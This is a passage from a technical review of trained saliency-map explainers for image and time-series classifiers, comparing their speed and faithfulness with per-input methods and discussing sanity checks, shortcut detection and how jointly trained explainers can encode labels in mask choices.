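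Computing a full curve for the finest grid would still take 784 runs of f. AHA uses 16 evenly spaced steps, so with that grid each step adds or removes about 49 cells. In a comparison of 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps, the insertion score improved up to 16 steps but hardly at all from 16 to 32.

The soft masks discourage maps with nearly equal values everywhere, even though only the order of the values counts in the real scores. Nearly equal values produce masks that half-hide everything, so f's output changes slowly along the curve. The loss is lower when the output drops or rises within the first few steps, which can happen when the values are clearly separated and the masks hide or keep each part of the input almost completely.

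The same ranking has to work for both the insertion and deletion curves, and *Learn to Rank* acknowledges that the result depends on what replaces the hidden parts. Because AHA is trained on insertion and deletion scores, good scores are weaker evidence for it than for methods that aren't. The paper therefore also tests AHA with two other faithfulness measures and against human outlines of objects, and reports that it does well on these.

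## How much time is saved, and how much faithfulness is lost?

A trained explainer produces a map in milliseconds, but training takes hours, so it saves time only if people need enough maps. The loss of faithfulness is harder to state. In several experiments, a search tailored to one image was no more faithful than a prediction, although it should have been.

### When training pays for itself

The break-even point is the number of maps after which the explainer has cost less time in total, training included:

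N = training time / (time per map of the per-input method − time per map of the explainer).

*Learn to Rank* reports that AHA, an explainer trained to optimise the insertion and deletion scores directly, took about 4.5 hours (16,200 seconds) to train for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer classifier that divides a picture into patches of 16×16 pixels. Each map then takes 0.016 seconds. MDA, a per-input method, takes 13.645 seconds to search for the order of patches that gives the best insertion and deletion scores for each picture. AHA therefore saves time overall after about 1,200 maps (16,200 / (13.645 − 0.016)).

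This calculation uses elapsed time, but training used four GPUs. Someone with four GPUs could also run MDA on four pictures at once, so it is fairer to count training as 18 GPU-hours, which makes every break-even point four times as high. The table adds three faster methods. TIS removes many different sets of patches and records f's output, ViT-CX scores patches by their effect on the output, and integrated gradients adds up f's gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one.

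| Per-input method | Seconds per map | Break-even by the clock (maps) | Break-even in GPU-hours (maps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDA | 13.645 | 1,200 | 4,800 |
| TIS | 1.167 | 14,000 | 56,000 |
| ViT-CX | 0.860 | 19,000 | 77,000 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.251 | 69,000 | 276,000 |

The last column is approximate, because the training ran on a different model of card from the one used for the timings.

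Making one map for each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures would take 190 GPU-hours with MDA, 16 with TIS, and about 18 with AHA, nearly all of it for training. Checking 8 points on each curve during training, instead of 16, cuts AHA's training time to about two hours with a small loss of quality. This lowers the number of maps at which AHA and TIS use equal GPU-hours to about 25,000.

If a map has to appear while a video is running, the time per map matters more than the total time. In that case 0.016 seconds is fast enough and 1.167 seconds is not, even if only a few maps are needed. But some methods are at least as fast as AHA without any training. Grad-CAM takes 0.014 seconds, and LeGrad, which uses gradients of the transformer's attention weights, takes 0.006. Training an explainer never saves time compared with these two, so the only reason to do it is to get better maps. AHA's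 maps do score better than LeGrad's here, with an insertion score of 0.611 against 0.567 and a deletion score of 0.138 against 0.167.

A fair comparison therefore sets the explainer against the fastest method that reaches the same quality. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) makes this comparison for neural operators, networks that predict how a physical system such as flowing water develops. On two of its problems, a sampling method needed about 950 and 3,600 times the trained explainer's runtime to match its faithfulness. On two others, integrated gradients matched it at comparable speed with one or two gradient steps, so training the explainer gave almost no advantage.

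The time saved also depends on the target classifier. Guo and colleagues report 0.6 to 3.1 milliseconds per image for DeepFaith, against 49 to 111 for integrated gradients. They note that many per-input methods slow down as the classifier grows, while their explainer hardly does, because it no longer runs the classifier. The same effect appears in the methods compared with AHA. MDA, for example, takes 1.8 seconds instead of 13.6 on ViT-B/32, which has only a quarter as many patches to process. But a large classifier also slows training, since most explainers have to run it at every step.

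### What the formula leaves out

The largest omission is the need to train a new explainer for every new classifier. A team that retrains its classifier every month must produce enough maps each month to make up for the time spent training the explainer. A million maps is easily enough, but a thousand is far too few.

Reusing an explainer trained for another classifier may reduce this problem. *Learn to Rank* applied the explainer trained for ViT-B/32 to ViT-B/16. The insertion score minus the deletion score was 0.650, compared with 0.715 for ViT-B/16's own explainer, a drop of 9%. In the other direction, it fell by 6%, from 0.723 to 0.683. Maps that MDA had optimised for one classifier lost more when tested on the other, with drops of 24% and 14%. However, the two classifiers are closely related, and the test covers only correctly classified pictures, where both probably rely on much the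 same evidence.

Some explainers also need training data that takes a lot of computation to produce. DeepFaith's one-time setup includes running 14 other methods on the training pictures. If the training labels come from the same slow method that the explainer is meant to replace, the break-even point can't be lower than the number of labels, so an explainer trained on 1,000 labels must produce at least 1,000 explanations before it saves time overall. FastSHAP doesn't need such labels, but it usually has to train a surrogate first.

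The formula also assumes that suitable data is available. AHA needs pictures that represent what the classifier will receive, and *Learn to Rank* acknowledges that these may be unavailable for a proprietary model. The amount of data seems to be less of a problem. In *FastSHAP*, an explainer trained on a tenth of Imagenette remained competitive, and one trained on a quarter beat most other methods by a wide margin.

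### The amortization gap

For a picture x, let m* be the mask with the lowest possible loss. The amortization gap is then

gap(x) = L(g(x; θ); x) − L(m*; x).

The term comes from *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018), which studies networks that compress data into a few hidden variables. There, too, one network predicts what a separate optimisation could have found for each example. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) distinguishes this gap from the approximation gap, which is the distance between the true answer and the best answer of the permitted form. The same distinction applies to masks. If a mask has to be a 7×7 grid, even m* can't trace a small object, and a better network or a longer search won't fix that.

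The amortization gap itself has three possible causes. The network may be too limited to produce the best mask for every picture. It may have learned something that holds for the training pictures but not for others. Training may also have stopped short of the best weights. To separate these causes, compare four average losses on new pictures:

average gap = (A − A*) + (B − A) + (C − B).

Suppose the loss is 0.10 with the best mask for each picture (A*), 0.14 with the best weights this network could have (A), 0.17 with the weights that fit the training pictures best (B), and 0.18 with the weights that training actually reached (C). The gap between C and A* is then 0.08, of which 0.04 comes from limited capacity, 0.03 from poor generalization and 0.01 from imperfect training. In this example, a larger network or more data would help, while longer training would make little difference. The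 training term, C − B, can be negative, because weights that fit the training pictures slightly less well sometimes work better on new ones.

The remedies can conflict. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues, again for networks that compress data, that too little capacity widens the gap but too much hurts generalization, so it restricts the network.

Amos recommends measuring the gap in most applications of amortization. This is difficult for masks because nobody knows m*. AHA's optional refinement gives a partial measurement. It starts from the trained explainer, adjusts the decoder's weights with a few gradient steps on the training loss for the one picture to be explained, and then draws the map again. The table shows the average effect of three steps over the 50,000 validation pictures.

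| | Insertion | Deletion | Insertion minus deletion | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 0.611 | 0.138 | 0.473 | 0.016 |
| Three refinement steps | 0.649 | 0.121 | 0.527 | 0.547 |

The best map for a picture must score at least as well as the refined map, so the gap in the combined score averages at least 0.054. The true gap may be much larger, because more steps continue to improve the insertion score, though by less and less after the third. Refinement also changes only the decoder, so it may be unable to produce the best map, and it optimizes the soft approximation of the scores that AHA uses in training.

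A higher score could also come from the refinement fitting quirks of f that happen to matter for this picture, but such quirks don't seem to explain the whole improvement, because two measures outside the training loss also improved. Both multiply the picture by the map, which darkens the areas the map marks as unimportant, and compare f's output before and after. The average drop in f's confidence fell from 15.9% to 12.5%, and the share of pictures for which confidence rose went from 36.8% to 42.3%.

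Refinement uses up much of the time that amortization saves. A refined map takes 34 times as long as an unrefined one, and the number of maps needed to break even with TIS rises from 14,000 to 26,000 when measured in wall-clock time, or to about 105,000 when measured in GPU-hours. Each refinement step also needs gradients from f, which the single pass does not require.

### When prediction beats search

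The amortization gap measures lost faithfulness only if masks with lower loss are more faithful, but a search on a single picture can find a mask that lowers the loss without being more faithful. The extreme case is the adversarial masks that Dabkowski and Gal warn about, because a mask that fools f through thousands of scattered pixels might have the lowest loss of all. Failing to find such a mask would add to the amortization gap, even though the mask would be a poor explanation.

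De Cao and colleagues provide the clearest measurement, because they knew the correct explanation for their digit-counting task. By design, the model's first layer can only mark which digits matter and the next layer does the counting, so credit should be spread evenly over the internal states for the two digits. DiffMask, their trained explainer, matched this almost exactly, with an average divergence of 0.00 from the correct attribution. Exact search for the smallest sufficient set, which has a hindsight bias, had a divergence of 0.27 out of a maximum of 0.69.

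Amortization alone doesn't remove this bias. De Cao and colleagues discuss an earlier method that also trains a network to predict masks, but gives it access to the model's later layers. The model has already computed its answer by those layers, so the network can keep what supports that answer and drop the alternatives the model also had to process. They infer this from the method's design and don't measure it. If they are right, nothing prevents the same bias in many image explainers, including the one by Phang and colleagues, which gets nearly all its information from the classifier's last layers.

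Nobody knows the correct saliency mask for a photograph, so the comparison between prediction and search has to rely on scores. The next table gives these scores for ViT-B/16 and the class it predicts. Two of them, "average drop" and "confidence rises", are measured after the unimportant areas are darkened.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Average drop, % (lower is better) | Confidence rises, % of pictures (higher is better) |
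|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHA, single pass | 0.138 | 0.611 | 15.9 | 36.8 |
| AHA, three refinement steps | 0.121 | 0.649 | 12.5 | 42.3 |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 11.2 | 45.6 |
| ViT-CX | 0.175 | 0.571 | 12.5 | 43.5 |
| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 48.7 | 13.3 |

Unlike TIS, AHA is trained to optimise deletion and insertion. Even so, the unrefined AHA is only marginally better than TIS on deletion and clearly worse on insertion. TIS is ahead of both versions of AHA on the two measures that neither method optimises. I would put more weight on those measures, which suggest that a single pass is somewhat less faithful than a good sampling method that takes about 70 times as long.

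MDA is the fairer comparison on deletion and insertion because it optimises the same two scores. It takes about 850 times as long as AHA's single pass, yet it only equals AHA on insertion and does worse on deletion. MDA tunes its maps to a blur filling for insertion and a black one for deletion, while the table averages over black, grey and blur, which may explain part of the result. But AHA also scored better when *Learn to Rank* repeated the test with MDA's own fillings and its selection of 5,000 pictures, with 0.862 against 0.856 for insertion and 0.147 against 0.232 for deletion. A more likely reason is that MDA can only rank whole patches, whereas AHA produces maps at single-pixel resolution. The result shows that a search can score worse than a prediction, but it doesn't show that the best possible map would score worse.

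*Learn to Rank* reports two other measures on the same 5,000 pictures. The first, MAS, depends on the size of the importance values as well as their order. MDA scored 0.497 on it, the unrefined AHA 0.471 and TIS 0.230. The second, ROAD, fills each hole with a noisy blend of its surroundings, so that the hole's shape provides less information. AHA scored highest on ROAD with 0.555, followed by TIS with 0.543 and MDA with 0.498. These results count in AHA's favour, but both measures still remove or restore pixels in order of importance, so they closely resemble the training objective. In a test of plausibility, AHA's maps also matched human outlines of objects about as well as MDA's did.

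AHA's advantage doesn't hold for every classifier. With ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, AHA had a much better deletion score than Grad-CAM (0.174 against 0.275), but Grad-CAM had the better insertion score (0.627 against 0.591). Three refinement steps raised AHA's insertion score only to 0.608. Grad-CAM needed no training and took 0.004 seconds.

### The trade-off in heartbeats

Comparing a slow method with a network trained to predict its output is a cleaner way to measure what is lost through amortization. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) does this for classifiers of time series such as electrocardiograms. It divides a heartbeat into the regions that cardiologists use, such as the sharp spike called the QRS complex, and removes a region by using a generator to replace it with a plausible alternative. The slow version tries many combinations of present and absent regions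 to compute Owen values, a form of Shapley values for grouped features. This takes 2.7 to 12.5 seconds per signal, depending on the dataset.

Menadjiev and colleagues built two fast versions. One uses the FastSHAP loss and needs a single pass. The other is trained on Owen values that the slow version computed for 400 to 1,000 signals. To explain a new signal, it first hides stretches of the signal in turn and records how the classifier responds, then runs its forward pass. It takes 9 to 35 milliseconds and is 290 to 710 times faster than the slow version.

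The table shows faithfulness, measured as the rank correlation between a region's importance and the change in the classifier's output when the generator replaces that region. The last column gives the best of four other methods.

| Data | Slow version | Fast, trained on Owen values | Fast, FastSHAP loss | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeats | 0.828 | 0.776 | 0.556 | 0.646 |
| Heartbeats with age and sex | 0.657 | 0.533 | 0.381 | 0.463 |
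| Synthetic signals with extra variables | 0.921 | 0.694 | 0.003* | 0.595 |
| Synthetic signals | 0.872 | 0.556 | −0.183* | −0.114 |

The two values with an asterisk come from a separate run, in which the slow version scored 0.784 and 0.620.

On ordinary heartbeats, the better fast version loses 0.052 in faithfulness, which is small given the speedup. On heartbeats with age and sex data, it loses 0.124. Menadjiev and colleagues call this loss statistically indistinguishable from zero, but they tested only 20 recordings, so they could easily have missed a real loss of this size. On synthetic signals, the loss of faithfulness is large, and the version trained with the FastSHAP loss function is no better than guessing.

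One possible explanation was that this version had trained by filling gaps with pieces of other signals, while the test filled them with the generator. Menadjiev and colleagues retrained it with the generator, and faithfulness changed by only about 0.01 in either direction. They conclude that in the synthetic data the classifier's response to a replaced region is close to noise, so a single-pass network has little to learn from. The slow version still works because it measures the response for each signal instead of predicting it. The better fast version also makes some measurements, and it does much better on synthetic signals. But it also differs in its architecture and training target, so it is unclear how much the measurements contribute.

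When Menadjiev and colleagues slightly disturbed the input, the FastSHAP version's explanations were more stable than the slow version's on real heartbeats, but less stable on synthetic signals. The other fast version agreed better than the slow one with the regions that cardiologists had marked on ordinary heartbeats, with overlap scores of 0.648 and 0.587. But it was also less faithful to the classifier, so closer agreement with experts is not evidence that amortization preserved faithfulness.

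### A small average loss can hide bad cases

A user needs to know whether the explanation for a particular input is sound, which averages don't show. In *Selective Explanations*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024) compared predicted Shapley values with nearly exact ones on two tabular and two text datasets. In one restaurant review that a language model classified as negative, the explainer missed "not amazing" and wrongly marked "better than".

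They then tried two methods of identifying such cases in advance. One trains 20 explainers with different random seeds and measures how much they disagree. The other trains an additional network to predict the explainer's error. The table gives the average squared error over all inputs and over the half that these methods rated most reliable. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Dataset | All inputs | More reliable half | Other half |
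|---|---|---|---|
| Income (table) | 0.014 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| News sharing (table) | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.039 |
| Restaurant reviews (text) | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Toxic language (text) | 0.032 | 0.007 | 0.057 |

For income and toxic language, the error in the less reliable half is about eight times that in the other half. For news sharing, the two halves hardly differ, so the warning is much less useful. On the text datasets, sorting the inputs by the network's predicted error worked almost as well as sorting them by the true error.

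For inputs with a warning, Monteiro Paes and colleagues also compute a quick estimate by sampling and mix the two:

λ·(predicted values) + (1 − λ)·(sampled values).

They choose λ, the weight on the predicted values, from separate data, with a different value for each level of predicted reliability. Mixing predicted and sampled values can help even when the sampled values are less accurate. Suppose the predicted values have a squared error of 0.03 and the sampled ones 0.06, and the errors are unrelated. The best λ is then 0.06 / (0.03 + 0.06), or two thirds, which gives the mixture a squared error of 0.02. In the experiments, using the sampled values alone made the explanations worse on two of the four datasets, while the mixture improved them on all four.

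This approach recovers much of the accuracy that amortization loses and keeps most of the speed, because only the doubtful inputs need sampling. Monteiro Paes and colleagues didn't test it on images. The warning also covers only the distance from exact Shapley values, not whether those values describe the model well.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A per-input method runs f on the picture it has to explain, so it measures f's response even if the picture is unlike any before it. An explainer relies on what it learned in training, so its masks may be less faithful on unfamiliar pictures. Amos listed this problem among the under-explored questions of amortization in 2022, and there is still little evidence on it for masks.

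*Learn to Rank* trained a copy of ViT-B/16 further on pictures in which every pair of sunglasses appeared with a small white circle. The new classifier learned the shortcut, and its accuracy on sunglasses with the circle rose to 100%. The explainer had been trained with the old classifier on pictures without the circle. In a single pass, it marked the usual features of sunglasses and missed the circle. When refinement used the new classifier, the map shifted towards the circle over up to five steps.

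The paper shows this only through examples and gives no scores. The test also changes both the classifier and the pictures, and no explainer could reflect a change in a model that it doesn't run. The failure is still realistic, because teams often fine-tune a classifier after deployment. An explainer trained before the fine-tuning would keep producing clean, plausible maps and hide the kind of shortcut that people hope to discover with them.

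The warnings of Monteiro Paes and colleagues might not help with unfamiliar inputs. The warnings were tested on held-out examples from the same datasets, and a network that predicts errors can be as wrong about unfamiliar inputs as the explainer itself. Refinement is a more direct check because it runs f on the new inputs, and refining a hundred pictures takes less than a minute. For AHA, three refinement steps normally raise the insertion score minus the deletion score by about 0.054. If the gain were several times larger on a sample of new pictures, the explainer would probably need retraining.

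## Does the mask describe the classifier or only the picture?

An explainer with its own vision encoder can recognise objects without the target classifier f, so it may learn to outline whatever object the class label names. Its masks would look sharp and match human outlines, and they would usually be right about f, because classifiers mostly rely on the object. But they would be wrong when people most need a mask, such as when f recognises polar bears by the snow.

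### Why training may not prevent outlining

The training loss somewhat discourages outlining, because f scores the masked picture. If f relies on the snow and the mask shows only the bear, f gives "polar bear" a low probability and the loss is high. But training minimises the average loss over all pictures. Suppose f relies on the object for 999 of 1,000 equally common classes and on the background for the last one. An explainer that always outlines the object might get a probability of 0.9 from f for the 999 classes and 0.1 for the exception. Its average loss, counting only −log of the probability, would be 0.108. Learning the exception would lower it to 0.105. Training could easily fail to achieve such a small gain, and the average loss would still look excellent.

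Changing the encoder only partly solves this. Stalder and colleagues trained theirs from scratch to keep out human outlines. *Learning to Explain: A Model-Agnostic Framework for Explaining Black Box Models* (Barkan, Asher and colleagues, 2023) starts the explainer as a copy of f, trains it on one picture per class, and then adjusts it for up to 25 more steps on each picture it explains. A copy of f brings in no outside knowledge of objects. However, f's features may describe the bear in detail even if its answer depends on the snow, for instance because the same features help it recognise other animals. An explainer could use those features to outline the bear.

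### What localization scores reward

Żołna, Geras and Cho (2018), in *Classifier-agnostic saliency map extraction*, tried to find all the evidence that any classifier could use. Their example is a dataset in which every picture shows the same image twice, side by side. One classifier may use only the left copy and another only the right, with equal accuracy. A mask that explains one of these classifiers should mark only the half that classifier uses, while a mask of all useful evidence should mark both halves.

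One method trains a single explainer against a changing pool of classifiers. The current classifier keeps learning from both ordinary pictures and pictures with the marked region hidden, so it learns to use whatever evidence the mask leaves visible. The explainer must then cover that evidence too. At each step, the explainer trains against either the current classifier or an earlier version, with equal probability.

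On ImageNet, this explainer, whose masks were not meant to describe any particular classifier, had a localization error of 36.1%, compared with 53.5% for the same architecture trained against one fixed classifier. Because localization improved when the masks no longer had to describe one classifier, a localization score can't measure how faithful a mask is to that classifier.

The size of the gap is misleading, though, because many of the fixed-classifier masks were adversarial, meaning they disrupted the classifiers without covering the evidence. Most classifiers failed on pictures with the marked region hidden, but recovered when Żołna and colleagues filled the holes from the surrounding pixels. When Phang and colleagues added a smoothness penalty and a loss on both regions, the gap shrank to about four points.

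The explainer could even find objects that its classifiers had no class for. Żołna and colleagues trained a version on 800 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and tested it on the other 200. Its average error on those 200 was 39.3%, compared with 37.4% for a version trained on all 1,000. No classifier in the pool had an output for the 200 classes, so the masks could not show evidence for them, and the explainer had instead learned to find objects in general.

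The shape of a mask also depends partly on the penalties the researcher chooses. In *EXP-CAM*, strong penalties on area and roughness left only a small distinctive region, while removing the area penalty made the mask spread over the whole object, much like a segmentation. Żołna and colleagues set their penalty so that the mask marked about half of each picture on average. A mask that covers the whole object may therefore reflect the penalty more than how much of the object f needs.

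### Signs that the classifier matters

Dabkowski and Gal's three explainers provide an informal test because they share an encoder and a training procedure but explain different classifiers. The masks for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 were very similar. Those for AlexNet were stronger and slightly larger, presumably because of the classifier. But this is a difference in how much the masks cover, and an explainer would also produce it by drawing a looser outline for a weaker classifier.

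Some masks cover more than the object. For skis and a bearskin hat, Dabkowski and Gal's masks included some of the surroundings, which they take as a sign that the classifier needs supporting evidence. In one of *EXP-CAM*'s examples, the mask for a dog also covers the leash. Such masks could reveal real shortcuts, but neither paper reports a separate check that the classifier used the additional region. Dabkowski and Gal acknowledge that their explainer may have biases of its own and suggest studying them.

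### Randomizing the classifier

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposes a test that doesn't require correct masks. The test is to replace the classifier's trained weights with random ones, all at once or layer by layer, and check whether the maps change. A map that stays the same can't depend on what the classifier learned.

Phang and colleagues applied this test to their explainers, and the masks became less similar to the originals as they randomized more layers. They also compared masks for a normal classifier with masks for one trained on shuffled labels. The rank correlation between the two sets of masks was 0.04 for the explainer of a fixed classifier and 0.13 for the one trained against a pool of classifiers. A measure that compares the directions of edges gave higher similarities, 0.49 and 0.52, which are hard to interpret without a baseline.

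These results are weaker evidence than they seem. Phang and colleagues' explainer reads the classifier's activations, so randomizing the classifier scrambles the explainer's input and would change the masks even if the explainer used those activations only to find objects. The explainer trained against a pool of classifiers also passes the test, although its masks are not meant to describe any one classifier.

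For an explainer that receives only the picture, the original test is uninformative in the opposite way, because the explainer would fail automatically. AHA and the explainers of Dabkowski and Gal and of Stalder and colleagues don't run f after training, so randomizing f doesn't change their masks. A fair version would randomize f and then retrain the explainer. There seems to be no published test of this kind for an explainer with its own encoder. Stalder and colleagues cite randomization tests as a reason to distrust some gradient-based maps, but don't report one for their own method.

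Even the retrained version of the test could detect only an extreme failure, in which the encoder and the penalties alone make the explainer outline objects. Training against a classifier with random weights would not by itself lead the explainer to mark the labelled object. An explainer that outlines objects when f works normally would therefore probably produce a different mask in this test and pass.

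Some papers also criticize the test for failing maps too easily. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that some of the original failures may come from the tasks used in the test. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) similarly argues that failure on one combination of method and task doesn't show that a method ignores the weights in general. According to *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), randomizing only the upper layers leaves some properties of the network's activations nearly unchanged, so the maps should stay somewhat similar. The same paper notes that random noise in a map can improve its result on the test.

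### Planting a shortcut

A planted shortcut gives the researcher a known answer to compare with the mask. To establish that answer for the polar bears, Dabkowski and Gal suggested testing the classifier on pictures with only snow and pictures with only a bear. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) does this systematically with small pictures of clothing. It plants a coloured patch, a background photograph or a tint that predicts the class, then tests each classifier on the clothing alone and on the shortcut alone. High accuracy on the shortcut alone shows that the classifier can use it, whatever a saliency map marks.

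*Hide and Seek* (2026) varies the strength of the shortcut by adding a coloured block, with one colour per class, to between 0% and 100% of the training pictures and training a separate classifier at each rate. As the rate rises, the classifier relies more on the block and becomes less accurate on clean pictures, so an explanation should give less importance to the real content. The paper's own method scores concepts and doesn't predict masks. The correlation between the importance it gave to the real content and the classifier's accuracy on clean pictures was 0.85 on one dataset and 0.82 on another.

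No published experiment seems to train a one-pass explainer on a classifier with a planted shortcut and measure how often the masks highlight that shortcut. The closest is in *Learn to Rank*, where the shortcut is a white circle on sunglasses. AHA missed the circle in a single pass and found it after refinement. But AHA had been trained with the clean classifier, so the result doesn't show whether an explainer trained with the shortcut classifier would have found the circle in one pass.

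The refinement result is still encouraging. Refinement changed only the decoder and left the DINOv3 encoder frozen, so an encoder trained on objects doesn't prevent AHA from marking a small artificial cue. But refinement fits the decoder to one picture. In ordinary training, sunglasses would be one class among 1,000, so the explainer would gain little on average by learning about the circle.

### Pictures the classifier gets wrong

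When a picture is misclassified, the class to be explained differs from the object in the picture. In one example from *Learn to Rank*, ViT-B/16 wrongly predicts "can opener", and AHA clearly marks the bottle caps, while the maps from competing methods are noisier. Since the explainer uses a frozen encoder from a different network, this is a good sign that it can do more than outline the correct object.

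The mask over the bottle caps does not prove that the classifier used them. AHA receives the class "can opener" as an input, so it might have learned only to mark whatever looks most like the requested class. It might then choose the caps without having learned anything about this classifier's mistakes.

Stalder and colleagues give an example in which the explainer was not given a class as input. It drew a substantial "bottle" mask for a picture without a bottle, even though training had penalised masks for absent classes. VGG-16 gave "bottle" a probability of over 60% for the same picture. The explainer may have learned what VGG-16 mistakes for a bottle. But it had also trained on the same pictures and labels as VGG-16, so the two networks may have made the same mistake independently.

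In other pictures, the largest mask belonged to a class that was not the classifier's top prediction. Stalder and colleagues suggest that the explainer may have learned to detect those objects better than the classifier, in which case those masks describe the picture rather than the classifier.

All of this evidence is from examples. Neither paper reports faithfulness scores for misclassified pictures alone. *Learn to Rank* reports separate averages for the predicted class and the true class, but both averages include the many pictures for which the two classes are the same. A more informative test would use pictures on which two classifiers disagree and check whether each explainer follows its own classifier.

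### Swapping the classifier

If an explainer describes its own classifier, its masks should fit that classifier better than they fit another one. *Learn to Rank* swaps explainers between ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, which tests this. The table gives insertion minus deletion on correctly classified pictures, with MDA, a per-input search, for comparison.

| Maps made for | Tested on ViT-B/16 | Tested on ViT-B/32 |
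|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, by AHA | 0.715 | 0.683 |
| ViT-B/32, by AHA | 0.650 | 0.723 |
| ViT-B/16, by MDA | 0.624 | 0.612 |
| ViT-B/32, by MDA | 0.473 | 0.708 |

Each classifier gets its best AHA maps from its own explainer. The order of the explainers reverses when the classifier changes, so the result can't be due to one explainer being better overall. The explainers must have learned something specific to their classifiers, although it could be as simple as how each classifier responds to holes of different sizes.

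However, most of the score remains after the swap. On ViT-B/16, the AHA maps made for the other classifier even scored higher than the maps MDA had optimised for ViT-B/16 itself (0.650 against 0.624). A map can therefore get a high insertion score and a low deletion score without much information about the particular classifier.

### When similar masks are correct

If two classifiers use the same evidence, faithful masks for them have to look alike. *Learn to Rank* suggests that its swap test showed small losses because classifiers that answer correctly tend to rely on similar parts of the object. MDA's maps support this explanation. MDA has no vision encoder of its own and works from f's responses, yet its maps for ViT-B/32 overlapped human outlines by 70%, compared with 67% for AHA. For ordinary pictures, an object-shaped mask may well be a fair description of what the classifier uses.

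But a mask is informative about f only if it would have been different had f relied on something else. Stalder and colleagues checked this by comparing their explainer's masks with human outlines of the objects. Their score is lower, and so better, when the mask is small and f still recognises the classes in the masked picture. For VGG-16 on VOC, the explainer scored −1.32 and the outlines −0.98. The explainer also scored better in two of the other three combinations of classifier and dataset, but worse with ResNet-50 on COCO (−0.64 against −0.88). The better scores suggest that the explainer found the parts of the object that matter most to f. However, the score favours small masks so strongly that hiding the whole picture scores −0.85 for VGG-16 on VOC, so an explainer might do well by drawing an outline that is too small.

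The doubled pictures of Żołna and colleagues would allow a clearer test. One could train one classifier with the right copy replaced by noise and another with the left copy replaced, and confirm that each relies on the copy it saw intact. One could then train an explainer for each classifier, using the same encoder and the same doubled pictures. An explainer that only segments the picture would mark the same objects in both halves for either classifier, while a faithful one would mark only the half that its classifier uses.

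## Can the explainer hide the answer in the mask?

The explainer can hide the answer in the mask if it trains together with the predictor that uses its masks. The explainer receives the whole input, so it can work out the answer and encode it in its choice of pixels. The predictor only has to learn which class each choice stands for. The pair then classifies accurately even though the visible pixels don't explain the classification.

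Suppose the task is to tell cats from dogs, and the explainer may show only one pixel. It shows the top left corner pixel of every cat picture and the top right corner pixel of every dog picture, and both pixels are plain background. A predictor trained on these masks learns that a visible left corner means "cat", and it is right whenever the explainer has classified the animal correctly.

Such a code can develop in training without anyone designing it. Early on, the masks for cats and dogs differ slightly by chance. The predictor lowers its loss by using that difference, and the explainer then lowers the loss further by making the difference larger. A fixed target classifier f doesn't learn from the masks, so it can't develop a code with the explainer, although adversarial masks can still fool it.

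### How much a mask can carry

Each image in MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, has 28×28 = 784 pixels. A mask that selects one pixel can convey 784 different messages, or log₂ 784 ≈ 9.6 bits. Identifying one of ten digits takes only log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, so the pixel's position is enough to encode the digit, even without the pixel's brightness.

Jethani and colleagues prove that, under joint training, the best possible explainer shows at most one feature per input if the input fully determines the label, there are no more classes than features, and the penalty grows with every feature shown. Suppose each class is assigned its own feature. The explainer can work out the class and show that class's feature, and the predictor can look up which class it stands for. The predictions are perfect, so no other solution can predict better, and any solution that shows two or more features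 has a higher penalty. An empty mask can also identify a class, so the lowest-penalty code shows no features for one of the classes.

The features in this code need not be related to the label. The penalty meant to keep explanations short even encourages the code, because showing the strokes that distinguish an 8 from a 3 incurs a larger penalty than showing one pixel that stands for "8".

A similar code works when the label is uncertain. Each possible mask can stand for one list of class probabilities. If a mask shows at most two of 784 pixels, 307,721 masks are possible, which is enough to convey a probability to five decimal places when there are two classes.

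These results describe the best solution, which training may not reach. The explainer also can't pass on the answer through the mask unless it can classify the input itself.

### One pixel for ten digits

Jethani and colleagues ran the joint methods L2X and INVASE on MNIST to find out whether real training produces such codes. The explainer had three hidden layers, enough to recognise digits itself, and the predictor had two. For each method, they tried several settings and chose the one that showed the fewest pixels while keeping accuracy within 5% of that of a model that receives the whole image. L2X doesn't penalise the number of pixels, but choosing the setting this way has a similar effect, and it led to a mask with one pixel.

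They then gave the same masked images to a separate model. It had been trained on random subsets of pixels and had never learned what the explainer's choices stood for. They did the same with 5,600 chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. The table gives the accuracy in percent. BASE-X is another joint method, which they built for comparison.

| Method | Digits: own predictor | Digits: separate model | X-rays: own predictor | X-rays: separate model |
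|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 | 75.0 | 54.0 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 | at least 73.0 | 52.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 | 74.3 | 51.7 |

With one visible pixel, L2X's predictor reached 96.0% accuracy, close to the 97.8% of a model that receives the whole digit. The separate model did little better than guessing. Part of this drop may be because the separate model wasn't trained on masks this sparse. But the pixel's brightness can't explain the 96.0%. A black-or-white pixel in a fixed position allows only two different answers, so it could identify at most about two digits in ten.

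The result for INVASE is harder to interpret because its masks hardly vary between digits, so they can encode less about the answer. Small differences between the masks may still have encoded the digit, but even without such a code, a predictor trained on exactly these pixels should classify them more accurately than a model trained on random subsets. The code is easier to see in BASE-X, which selected few or no pixels for the digits 1 and 7.

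On the X-rays, L2X could show ten patches. Its predictor was almost as accurate as a model given the whole image (78.0%), while the separate model was close to the 50% expected from guessing. To diagnose an enlarged heart, a doctor compares the widths of the heart and chest, so a useful mask should show the edges of both, but L2X's masks left out many of those pixels. Two radiologists ranked the masks of four methods on 50 X-rays by whether they showed enough for a diagnosis, and L2X came last on average.

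### Features that decide which features matter

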